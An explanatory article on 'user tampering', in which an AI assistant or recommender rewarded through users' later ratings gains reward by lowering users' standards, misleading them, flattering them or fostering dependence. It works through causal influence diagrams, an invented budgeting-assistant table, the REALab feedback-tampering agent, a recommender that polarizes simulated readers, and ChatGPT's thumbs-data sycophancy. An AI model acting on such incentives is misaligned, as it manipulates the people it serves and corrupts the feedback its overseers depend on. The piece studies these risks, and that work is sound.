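# User tampering incentives when AI assistants are rewarded through users' later judgments

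## Assistants rewarded by what their users say afterwards

Many AI assistants learn in part from their users' judgments. A user presses a thumbs-up button, answers a survey or picks the better of two replies, and the developer uses the response to train the assistant or to decide which version to release. A *later judgment* is any rating, comparison or endorsement that a user gives after the assistant has acted and that counts towards its reward. An assistant can earn good judgments by serving the user well, by misleading her about how well it served her, or by changing her so that she judges the same service more kindly. *User tampering* is changing a user's preferences, opinions or standards as a means to higher reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) introduced the term in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which is about the software that picks what people see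 on news and social media sites.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes reinforcement learning roughly as learning from numerical rewards, positive for good behaviour and negative for bad. Its early example is Arthur Samuel's draughts program, shown on television in 1956, which had learned to beat Samuel. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The *reward* is the number the learner receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more probable.

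The usual mathematical frame for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are fixed, and a reward function R. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there.) The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

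R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H),

where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, and so on for H steps. The number H is the *optimization horizon*: how many steps of reward count when the learner scores an action. A system with H = 1 is *myopic*, since only the reward of the present step counts. Many formulations also include a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a future reward weighs against an immediate one.

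In a news recommender, as Kasirzadeh and Evans describe it, the action is the article offered, the reward is a click or a like, and the state is typically a record of how recent recommendations did, such as the number of clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. They imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to read an article on federal politics. The reward therefore depends partly on something inside the user that the system never observes.

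A user's *evaluative state*, written Θ, is everything in her that determines how she rates a given outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls it the cognitive state and includes preferences, beliefs and emotions in it. Here, Θ also includes standards and mood. A standard MDP has one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent a user who would have rated the same event 4 in March and 7 in June.

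### How a later judgment reaches the assistant

The quickest form of later judgment is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a chat. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways these ratings can shape a chatbot. First, they can directly affect training. During reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's responses to prompts using a mixture of reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Thumbs data from ChatGPT users was one of those signals in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. Second, before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. These results don't change the candidate model, but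 they help OpenAI decide whether to release it to everyone.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies mainly on comparisons. People rank possible answers, and the system learns a measure of quality from the rankings, then improves against that measure. The rankers are often paid annotators, who aren't affected by the advice they rank. Carroll and colleagues still treat the annotators' comparisons as retrospective judgments, because annotators choose after reading text that may have swayed their choice, for example through flattery or an air of authority.

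A user can also wait to compare assistants until she has seen how their advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated users. In the main setting, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose specifications only the chatbot can see. She buys one or none of them, learns something about how her decision turned out, and then says which of two such services she prefers. A large language model plays the shopper and also supplies the outcome. The researchers gathered 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train the chatbot by two methods. In one, they trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts which service the judge would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained the chatbot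 directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under either method, the chatbot becomes more likely to do whatever the judge preferred. The timing of the comparison mattered a great deal in these experiments, since training on feedback given at the end of the chat raised the shoppers' satisfaction while their purchases got worse.

A survey sent some weeks later gives slower and less precise feedback. One answer may cover dozens of conversations, so a developer can hardly tell which reply led to it. The answer could still serve as a single reward for the whole series, but surveys are probably better suited to choosing between versions of an assistant. A developer could give half the users one version and half another, survey both groups a month later, and keep the version with the higher average. Of all these forms of feedback, the survey gives an assistant the most time both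 to do the user some good before she answers and to change how she answers.

### The worry, and where it came from

The worry about such assistants rests on four premises.

1. The assistant's reward depends on the user's later judgment.
2. That judgment depends on her evaluative state as well as on what actually happened to her.
3. The assistant's actions affect her evaluative state.
4. Training and selection favour whatever raises the reward.

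Training and selection will favour an action that makes the user easier to please if this raises her rating of the assistant more than the resulting poorer service lowers it.

Some of these premises are more secure than others. Developers build these systems so that reward depends on the judgment, and the judgment depends on Θ almost by definition. The claim that assistants affect Θ is trivially true in a weak sense, because any conversation can change a belief or a mood, but the conclusion requires an effect that lasts until the rating, increases the reward, and is large enough to outweigh any reward lost in producing it. How often assistants have such an effect is an empirical question. The last premise is also incomplete, because a learning algorithm can reinforce an action only if it tries that action and credits the extra reward to it.

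Carroll and colleagues give an example in which all four premises hold. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the best policy by that measure is to stop following her original request and support her eating junk food. Alice ends up sincerely content, and her ratings would be honest. She knows what she is eating but minds it less than she used to.

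The best-known early statement of the argument is a passage about social media in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers algorithms that choose posts to maximize the chance of a click. He argues that the better solution for such an algorithm is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just learn what the user likes, because it can reliably find something a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

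That claim attributes a lot to the mechanism. A recommender can gain many clicks just by learning what a person already likes, which is easier than changing her preferences, and on a real platform those gains might well be much larger than any from changing them. Some apparent changes of taste may also not be changes in what the person wants. If someone discovers a channel with two hundred episodes, her future clicks become easier to predict, though she may want exactly what she wanted before. Russell was more careful in his Senate testimony four years later. He wrote that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that recommenders manipulate users in this way, and complained that nobody outside the companies could run the large-scale experiments that would test it, because the platforms do not give researchers access. He now based the link between extremity and predictability on common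 sense.

A recommender rewarded for clicks gains when its users become predictable. The same argument applies to assistants rewarded for ratings, except that they gain when users become lenient. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, therefore describe systems that make people easier to satisfy.

Neither version requires the system to intend anything. A behaviour is *incentivized* here if it would raise the measured reward, whether or not the system ever learns it. One can therefore establish an incentive from the set-up alone, and causal influence diagrams, which map what an agent's choice can affect, exist for that purpose. A system can also learn to act on the incentive without intending to. Suppose that in a few thousand out of a million chats an assistant happens to remark that everyone overspends in December, and the users who read this go on to give slightly higher ratings. The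 training update makes such remarks a little more common, and the process doesn't need a representation of anyone's standards or a plan to lower them. Russell says that the content-selection algorithms he is worried about "aren't particularly intelligent". Selection between finished versions needs even less, since it works if a product manager keeps whichever one scored better.

### An invented example: the budgeting assistant

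The following case and its numbers are invented. A woman asks an assistant to help her clear a credit card debt and start saving, and three months later the company asks her to rate the assistant. The assistant can act in four ways.

The assistant can do the work by going through her statements, finding the subscriptions she forgot about, and drawing up a plan that she won't much enjoy. It can gloss over problems by telling her that her finances are in good shape and leaving out what the card is costing her. It can give her some real help but lower her standards by reminding her every week that hardly anyone her age saves and that a missed target is nothing to worry about. Or it can teach her to judge better by showing her how to read a statement, compare interest rates, and tell a sound plan from a bad one.

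Each way of acting has three numbers. The *immediate impression* is how she would rate the assistant at the end of the first chat. The *outcome* is how well things go for her, by the standards she held at the start. The *shift* is the change in her leniency, measured as the points her changed evaluative state adds to or subtracts from the rating she would otherwise have given the outcome. By the time of the later rating she has seen her bank balance, so the immediate impression no longer counts, and the rating is the outcome plus the shift.

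| What the assistant does | Immediate impression | Outcome by her original standards | Shift in leniency | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Glosses over problems | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lowers her standards | 5 | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| Teaches her to judge better | 4 | 7 | −2 | 5 |

A reward based on the later rating favors lowering her standards, which scores 7, over doing the work, which scores 6. Lowering her standards leaves her with an outcome two points worse, so it scores higher only if it makes her more than two points more lenient. With a shift of +1, it would score 5. Readers who doubt that a chatbot can move people that far can dispute the size of the shift and still accept the rest of the argument. The company sees only the last column, so it can't tell whether a 7 came from a woman who was well served or from one who has stopped expecting much.

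The table includes a teaching row because influence on users is not inherently bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that for some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, beneficial influence may be the main reason to have them. A student who has learned to write will judge a mediocre essay more harshly than she did before, whether she or a chatbot wrote it. Similarly, teaching the woman with the budget changes her evaluative state, just as lowering her standards does. It leaves her with the best finances in the table, but she now notices faults in the assistant's plan that she would once have missed, and she takes off two points for them.

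## How a causal influence diagram shows an incentive

The budgeting example relied on numbers that no developer has, such as how many points of leniency a weekly reminder adds. A *causal influence diagram* doesn't need them. It uses arrows to show which variables affect which, and it marks the agent's choice and its reward. Sometimes the arrows alone are enough to rule out an incentive.

### Nodes and arrows

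The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes (diamonds) stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. All other nodes are chance nodes (circles). An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable causally affects another. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

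*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the students' test results both directly and through attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs from the lecturer's decision to illness, so the lecturer would like a healthier class but cannot bring one about. Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive whenever it would gain from setting a variable at will, even if its decision could not affect that variable. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. Carey and colleagues wanted to count only what an agent can bring about through its own decision.

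### The definition and its graphical test

Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg named this narrower notion the *instrumental control incentive* in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Besides the graph, the definition needs a function for each chance and utility node. The function computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and some random noise.

X_d is the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the total utility if X took that value while everything else went on as it does under the agent's actual decision. Suppose the lecturer keeps the lecture offline, X is attendance, and d is putting the lecture online. Then U_{X_d} is the test result of students who have no online lecture but stay away in the same numbers as if they had one.

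There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some decision context pa_D (a set of values the agent might observe before choosing) and some alternative decision d such that

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa_D].

This wording follows Carey and colleagues because the 2021 paper leaves the alternative decision implicit. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a plainer reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

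In the budgeting table, the best action is lowering the user's standards, which scores 7 (4 for the outcome and 3 for the shift in leniency). If doing the work is the alternative and only her evaluative state Θ responds to it, the outcome stays at 4, the shift drops to 0, and the rating falls from 7 to 4. The two ratings differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Θ.

A difference in reward in either direction satisfies the definition, so there can be an incentive on Θ even when the best policy leaves the user's standards alone. Suppose the reminders added only 1 point of leniency. The best action would then be doing the work, for a rating of 6. But if her evaluative state alone took the value that the reminders would have given it, the rating would be 7. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that part of the reward depends on the agent's influence over the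 variable, not that tampering increases the total reward.

The graphical test does not use these numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because without a path from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, and without a path from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. To show that the path is sufficient, we can take any graph that has one, let each variable on the path copy the one before, and reward the agent according to the last value. The agent's utility then depends on X, and X depends on its decision.

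*MONA* (2025), which proposes a way of training agents to look only one step ahead, uses the theorem to compare these agents with ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Paths run from an ordinary agent's action to every later state and reward, so the agent can have a control incentive on all of them. For a MONA agent, the paths reach only the state and rewards of the current step.

### A diagram of the rated assistant

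The diagram below is an illustration. The closest published diagram, in *Agent Incentives*, shows a recommender whose posts influence a user's opinions, which then influence her clicks.

The diagram starts with a decision node A, the assistant's response. In the budgeting case, A has to cover everything the assistant does over three months. An information link runs from the user's messages to A because the assistant reads them before it answers. Another arrow runs from A to the outcome O, the state of her finances, because good advice improves them.

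She can rate O only by what she has seen of it, so the diagram needs a node E for her evidence: her bank balance, any letters from the card company, and whatever the assistant has told her about how things are going. E has arrows from O and A. Her evaluative state at the time of the rating, Θ, also has an arrow from A, since months of conversation can change what she expects of herself and of an assistant. The utility node R, her rating, depends on E and Θ, which gives three routes from A to R.

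| Route | Path | In the budgeting case |
|---|---|---|
| Serving her | A → O → E → R | Her debt shrinks, and she sees this and rates it |
| Misleading her | A → E → R | The assistant tells her that her finances are in good shape, and she rates what she believes |
| Changing her | A → Θ → R | She has come to expect less, and gives the same balance a higher rating |

The outcome, the evidence and the evaluative state each lie on a path from A to R, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on all three. It admits none on the standards the user arrived with, because no path leads from A to them.

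The test applies to variables, though, and two of the routes pass through the same one, E. Suppose the user has checked her bank balance before she rates the assistant, and gives no weight to what the assistant said about it. The arrow from A to E then disappears, which removes the misleading route. E still has an instrumental control incentive, because the assistant can still improve her evidence by improving her finances. A developer therefore can't tell from an incentive on E whether the assistant gains by informing the user or by fooling her. The developer has to look at the individual paths, as designers of *path-specific objectives* do when they count an action's effects only along permitted paths.

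The third incentive disappears if either arrow on its route, A → Θ or Θ → R, is missing. Θ → R is present by definition when the reward is the user's judgment. A developer could remove it by basing the reward on her bank balance instead. Without that change, the incentive disappears only if A → Θ is missing.

To rule out the incentive on Θ, there must be no path, direct or indirect, from the assistant's decision to the user's evaluative state. That is hard to arrange for an assistant that talks to her. It might hold for software that silently moved money between her accounts, but even there the diagram may be too simple. If her savings grow, she may come to expect more, which calls for an arrow from O to Θ and opens the path A → O → Θ → R. Reading her bank statement could also change her expectations.

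### What the arrows leave open

If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out an incentive whatever the numbers are, but the presence of a path only leaves an incentive possible. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, presents the graphical criteria as tools for ruling incentives out, which they do whenever the graph alone is enough. Everitt, Fox and colleagues count it as a limitation that graphical analysis gives only a yes-or-no answer. For example, the arrow A → Θ looks the same whether the reminders add 3 points of leniency or a hundredth of a point.

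The conclusion also depends on which arrows the modeller draws. Someone who believes that a budgeting app can't change anyone's attitude to debt will leave out A → Θ, apply the theorem correctly, and conclude that the app has no incentive to change it. If the belief is wrong, nothing in the diagram will show it. Finding the mistake would take an experiment, such as one that randomly assigned users to different versions of the assistant and later asked all of them to rate the same set of accounts.

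The theorem covers a single decision, but an assistant makes thousands over a long relationship. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One is to hold all decisions but one fixed, which is unrealistic if the others would adapt. The other is to treat the whole policy as one decision, as the diagram above does with A, but then the diagram cannot show whether the incentive belongs to the first chat or to the reminder in week nine.

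A system can also behave as if it had an incentive that the criterion doesn't detect. The same post gives the example of an *actor-critic* learner, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's objective is the critic's score, and no path to that score runs through the state of the world. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world, because the critic has learned to predict real rewards.

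Something similar could happen with a chatbot trained against a reward model. The reward model scores each reply immediately, so no path to the score runs through the reader's evaluative state. But if the reward model was trained on earlier users' ratings, and some replies had made those users more lenient, it may score similar replies highly. The diagram therefore has to include the process that produced the reward model, because a developer who drew only the last stage of training would find no incentive on Θ and could still end up with a chatbot that lowers people's standards.

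Even a complete and accurate diagram doesn't show whether training will produce the behaviour. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm and the available computing power. An incentive is *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with ample capacity and data.

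Researchers have continued to use and extend the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the standard form to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) builds on versions with several agents and adds a *causal Bayesian game*, which allows for uncertainty about the causal structure. For the rated assistant, a diagram with several agents could include the user as a second decision-maker, who might mark the assistant down once she suspects it of flattering her. A causal Bayesian game would let a developer who isn't sure whether A → Θ exists put a probability on it.

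### Incentive and intention

An incentive is a property of the agent's situation, so it doesn't establish whether an agent that lowers a user's standards does so *in order to* get a better rating. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of this kind of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

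With the original budgeting numbers, the assistant lowers the user's standards and scores 7. If doing the work were guaranteed to leave her just as lenient, the assistant would score 6 + 3 = 9 by doing it. Her leniency is therefore part of why the assistant makes its choice, and the assistant intends it.

Now suppose that the reminders add only 1 point and that the assistant can only do the work or lower her standards. It does the work and scores 6. Lowering her standards would score 4 if her leniency somehow stayed where it was, so the assistant has no intention concerning her standards, though it still has an instrumental control incentive on them. If the assistant could also teach her to judge better, teaching would score 5 because it makes her stricter, but it would score 7 if her standards stayed the same. By this definition, an assistant that does the work instead of teaching intends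 to keep her standards from rising.

Intention also depends on how the agent models the world, whereas an incentive can exist in the real environment without the agent representing it. For example, the chatbot that picked up the remark about December overspending might keep making it to people who are already as lenient as they could be. The incentive would explain how the habit arose, but the chatbot wouldn't intend to make anyone lenient. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so the graph can't distinguish the two.

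One suggested way to test whether an assistant is aiming at an outcome is to fix that outcome in advance and see whether its behaviour changes. In one experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to get a user to say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. The equivalent test for a budgeting assistant would be to tell it that the user has already stopped worrying about her savings target, and see whether it stops reassuring her.

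The result could be hard to interpret. In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had intended him to learn. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A budgeting assistant might likewise stop reassuring a user who isn't worried just because the user doesn't need it.

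## Tampering with the reward, misleading the user and changing the user

Researchers who accept that a system can get more reward by changing its users still disagree about what kind of fault this is. Some call it tampering with the reward, and others call it tampering with the environment. The label matters because a remedy designed for one fault may rest on assumptions that are false for the other.

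### Observed and intended reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two rewards that an ordinary MDP does not separate. The *observed reward*, R(S_t; ρ_t), is the number the agent receives at time t. The *intended reward*, R(S_t; ρ\*), is the number it would receive if the reward function encouraged exactly the task the designer had in mind. Here S_t is the state of the world, ρ_t are the reward function's settings at time t, and ρ\* are the intended settings. The actual settings can differ from the intended ones, sometimes because of the agent's own actions.

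An agent engages in *reward-function tampering* when it influences the reward function by breaking a condition the user relied on in expecting that function to match the intended one. The simplest example is rewriting the function's code. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

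Reward-function tampering also includes *feedback tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the human input that trains or corrects the function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the mistake, but the agent can also avoid her and change the settings itself by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent's best policy is to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both.

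In *input tampering*, the agent corrupts the information the reward function uses, without changing the function itself. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. An agent can also change its input without tampering, as a robot does when it turns its head and its camera shows something different. The agent tampers only if it changes the relationship between the input and the facts that matter for the task by more than the designer intended.

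An agent can also collect unintended reward without tampering with anything, by *gaming* a badly designed reward. If a company surveys users only about whether the assistant was polite, the assistant can score well by being polite even when it is useless.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard MDP doesn't contain enough information to identify reward-function tampering. The modeller also has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which conditions the user expects to hold. Much of the disagreement about user tampering comes from different choices about what counts as the reward function.

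### When user tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans add a variable θᵀ to the causal influence diagram of their recommender. It represents the user's interests that the system's records don't capture. A recommendation can change θᵀ at the next step, and θᵀ affects what the user clicks on after that. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so θᵀ doesn't distinguish a user with new values from one with a false belief.

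Under their first definition, user tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an *instrumental goal* to affect θᵀ at some time step. An instrumental goal requires more than an instrumental control incentive. The recommender must be able to influence the variable, and doing so must raise its expected reward. Despite the name, the definition doesn't imply that a particular algorithm will learn to tamper.

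The second definition compares the policy the recommender learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if the two policies would make different recommendations in at least one state.

This second definition covers more than manipulation. Suppose a recommender learns that clickbait puts people off a topic and therefore shows less clickbait. If recommendations couldn't put anyone off, the same training would have produced a system that showed more of it. The definition therefore counts the real system's restraint as exploiting user tampering. Two runs of one algorithm may also differ in some rarely visited state by chance, for reasons unrelated to users. Applying the definition to a real product would therefore require comparing many runs and checking which way the difference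 pushes people.

### Clicks as the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not a form of reward tampering. A recommender's reward function is an explicit rule that converts a click into a number. Recommendations leave this rule unchanged but affect the probability of a click, which belongs to the transition function. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat the user as part of the environment and call the fault *transition tampering*. They also point out that reward-function tampering presupposes a fixed intended setting, the ρ\* above. A reader's interests have no fixed value because they change in response to what she reads.

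Everitt and colleagues had classed the same behaviour differently. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to generate more likes. In their view, if this is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, the algorithms are already tampering with their reward process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the rule for scoring clicks stays the same. This shows that the recommender isn't tampering with the reward *function*, but it may still be tampering with the function's input, which is clicks. Clicks are a sensible input only as long as people tend to click on things that are useful to them. A system that gets a reader to click on things that are no use to her has broken that relationship, much as the GPS bug does for the car. If the designer wanted only clicks, there was no such relationship to break, and the system is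 working as intended. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, provided that the recommender has some purpose beyond clicks.

### The user's own rating as the reward

When users rate an assistant, a modeller can choose where the reward function begins. The modeller can treat the company's software as the reward function, so that when a user types 7, the software records a reward of 7. The software never changes, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's argument applies unchanged. The modeller can instead treat the user's judgment as the reward function. Her evaluative state Θ then plays the role of the settings ρ, and an assistant that lowers her standards has changed the reward function.

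The second option fits ratings better than clicks, because a company that asks a user for a rating is asking her to judge the value of the service. A reader clicks for her own reasons, and the rule assigns a value to the click.

For the budgeting assistant, the classification would be as follows.

| What the assistant does | If the software is the reward function | If the user's judgment is the reward function |
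|---|---|---|
| Changes the score in the company's database | Reward-function tampering | Reward-function tampering |
| Tells her that her finances are fine when they aren't | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| Lowers her standards | Input tampering | Reward-function tampering |

Only the last row depends on the choice. Misleading her is input tampering either way, because the rating is then based on information that no longer reflects the state of her finances.

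The mathematics doesn't settle which option is correct. Carroll and colleagues model the situation as a *dynamic reward MDP*, or DR-MDP. It has a separate reward function R_θ for each evaluative state θ, and a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the user together. The evaluative state thus appears in both the reward and the transitions. A modeller who dislikes this can fold θ into the state by writing s̃ = (s, θ) and defining one fixed reward function,

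R̃(s̃, a, s̃′) = R_θ(s, a, s′).

Changing the user's standards is now a transition like any other. Under this definition, she judges each event by the standards she holds at the time, so anyone who thinks her original standards should count would need a different function. As Carroll and colleagues say, adding θ to the state doesn't settle which θ should be used to judge events.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, avoid choosing between these categories by treating them all as corrupted feedback. One of their examples is a personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. They define the true reward as her satisfaction according to her idealized preferences before any manipulation. A *corruption function* converts the true feedback into the feedback the assistant receives, and it covers both her state of mind and any bias in her information. They argue that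 if the agent observes identical feedback, it makes no difference whether it tampers with a function or with the function's output at every step.

That is correct as far as the learner is concerned, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Showing the user her accounts will correct a false belief about her finances, but it won't do much for a user who has already seen them and no longer minds. The definition also requires a set of preferences from before any manipulation, which is the fixed point that Kasirzadeh and Evans say a reader doesn't have. The budgeting user's original standards might serve over three months, but probably not over ten years, because she would have changed anyway.

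Kumar and colleagues built a simulation in which an agent is supposed to collect apples in a three-dimensional room but can also tamper with its feedback. Two movable blocks stand in for the person giving feedback, and the distance between them along one axis encodes the reward. Moving one block corrupts the reward temporarily, like a false report of satisfaction, while moving the other corrupts it permanently, like a lasting change in preferences. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

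The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will learn to tamper when tampering is easy and earns a high reward. Moving the blocks earned far more reward than the apples did. In several experiments, the researchers had to adjust the distance to the blocks, because an agent that started too far away didn't explore enough to discover that it could tamper. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when the task involves talking to the supervisor, as a chatbot's does.

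In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) instead treat influence on a user's preferences or mood as a source of *reward misspecification*, meaning that she gives positive feedback for situations that don't benefit her. They add that the incentive to influence her exists even in a single exchange, because she has to read a post before deciding whether to like it.

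### Flattery, true arguments, expectations and dependence

Suppose a user gives a high rating to an assistant that served her badly. To find out why, we could show her an accurate account of the outcome and ask her to rate the assistant again. If the rating falls, the assistant had probably misled her. If it stays the same, the assistant may have changed her. Some cases are harder to classify.

Flattery can work in either way. Suppose the budgeting assistant tells the woman that her plan is one of the most disciplined it has seen. If she concludes that her finances are better than they are, an accurate account of them should correct the rating. If the compliment only puts her in a good mood, that account won't help much, but waiting a day might. Mood is part of her evaluative state, but it isn't a preference, opinion or standard, so a passing good mood doesn't count as user tampering. Months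 of compliments might go further and teach her to judge an adviser by how it makes her feel.

A true argument can also raise a rating by changing someone's mind. Suppose the woman wanted to see her savings grow, and the assistant persuades her to first clear a card that charges 22% interest. She now approves of a plan that she would have marked down in March. Formally, this looks the same as lowering her standards, because in both cases her evaluative state changes and the rating rises. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind a DR-MDP, but not its mathematics, can make an objectionable influence seem desirable. Distinguishing the two therefore requires something outside the formal model.

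Ward, Everitt and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence. A commenter on the post objected that nothing is covert in itself, because anything can appeal to somebody's biases. The reply was that influence is covert, roughly, when it bypasses a person's rational deliberation. By that test, an argument about interest rates is acceptable if the woman can check it for herself.

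Training can favour a remark like "Hardly anyone your age saves" for its effect on ratings, even if the statistic is accurate. Asking whether training would still have produced the remark if the remark had no effect on the user's judgment is therefore more informative than asking whether it is true. This applies Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison to a single sentence.

Expectations are hard to classify because they are beliefs that also serve as standards. Suppose the assistant can save the woman £50 a month but tells her to expect £20. She is delighted with the £50, and an accurate account of her finances doesn't change her rating, because she was wrong only about what was possible. Telling her what a good adviser could have done would probably lower her rating, so this is closer to misleading her than to changing her. The weekly reminders in the original example are different, because she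 may know exactly what she could have saved and not mind.

Dependence is the hardest of these cases to classify. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, so that her preferences become easier to predict and satisfy. A budgeting assistant could create a more ordinary dependence by doing everything itself. After a year, the woman has stopped opening her statements and couldn't draw up a budget alone. She rates the assistant highly, and in one sense she is right to, because she needs it more than she did. She may have no false beliefs and the same standards as before, so a developer who looked only for lies and lowered standards would miss the change in her situation. Measuring the outcome by her original standards would reveal the change only if the measure included her ability to manage her own money. She also has fewer ways to check what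 the assistant tells her, which would make it easier to mislead her later.

### A recommender that polarizes simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation to see whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. In each episode, their recommender suggests 30 articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. It receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks on an article and 0 otherwise. Its only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

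The training population has five readers, each with a starting probability of clicking on each source.

| Reader | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A hand-written rule determines how readers change. Whenever a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, the rule multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor p, whose average is above 1. The same rule applies to right-wing readers with the sides reversed, and centrists don't change. Under the formal rule, the probability can rise as high as 1, but Kasirzadeh and Evans capped it at 0.75 in the experiment because they thought it unrealistic for someone to click on everything from her own side.

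They trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it from experience. They ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each reader. With each left-wing reader, it spent most of the first quarter of an episode offering centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing readers and recommended articles the centrist reader already liked.

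Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern, without training a second recommender for comparison in a world where articles don't change readers. The inference seems safe because, once the system knows that a reader is on the left, showing her a right-wing article that she clicks on one time in ten gains little unless it changes her.

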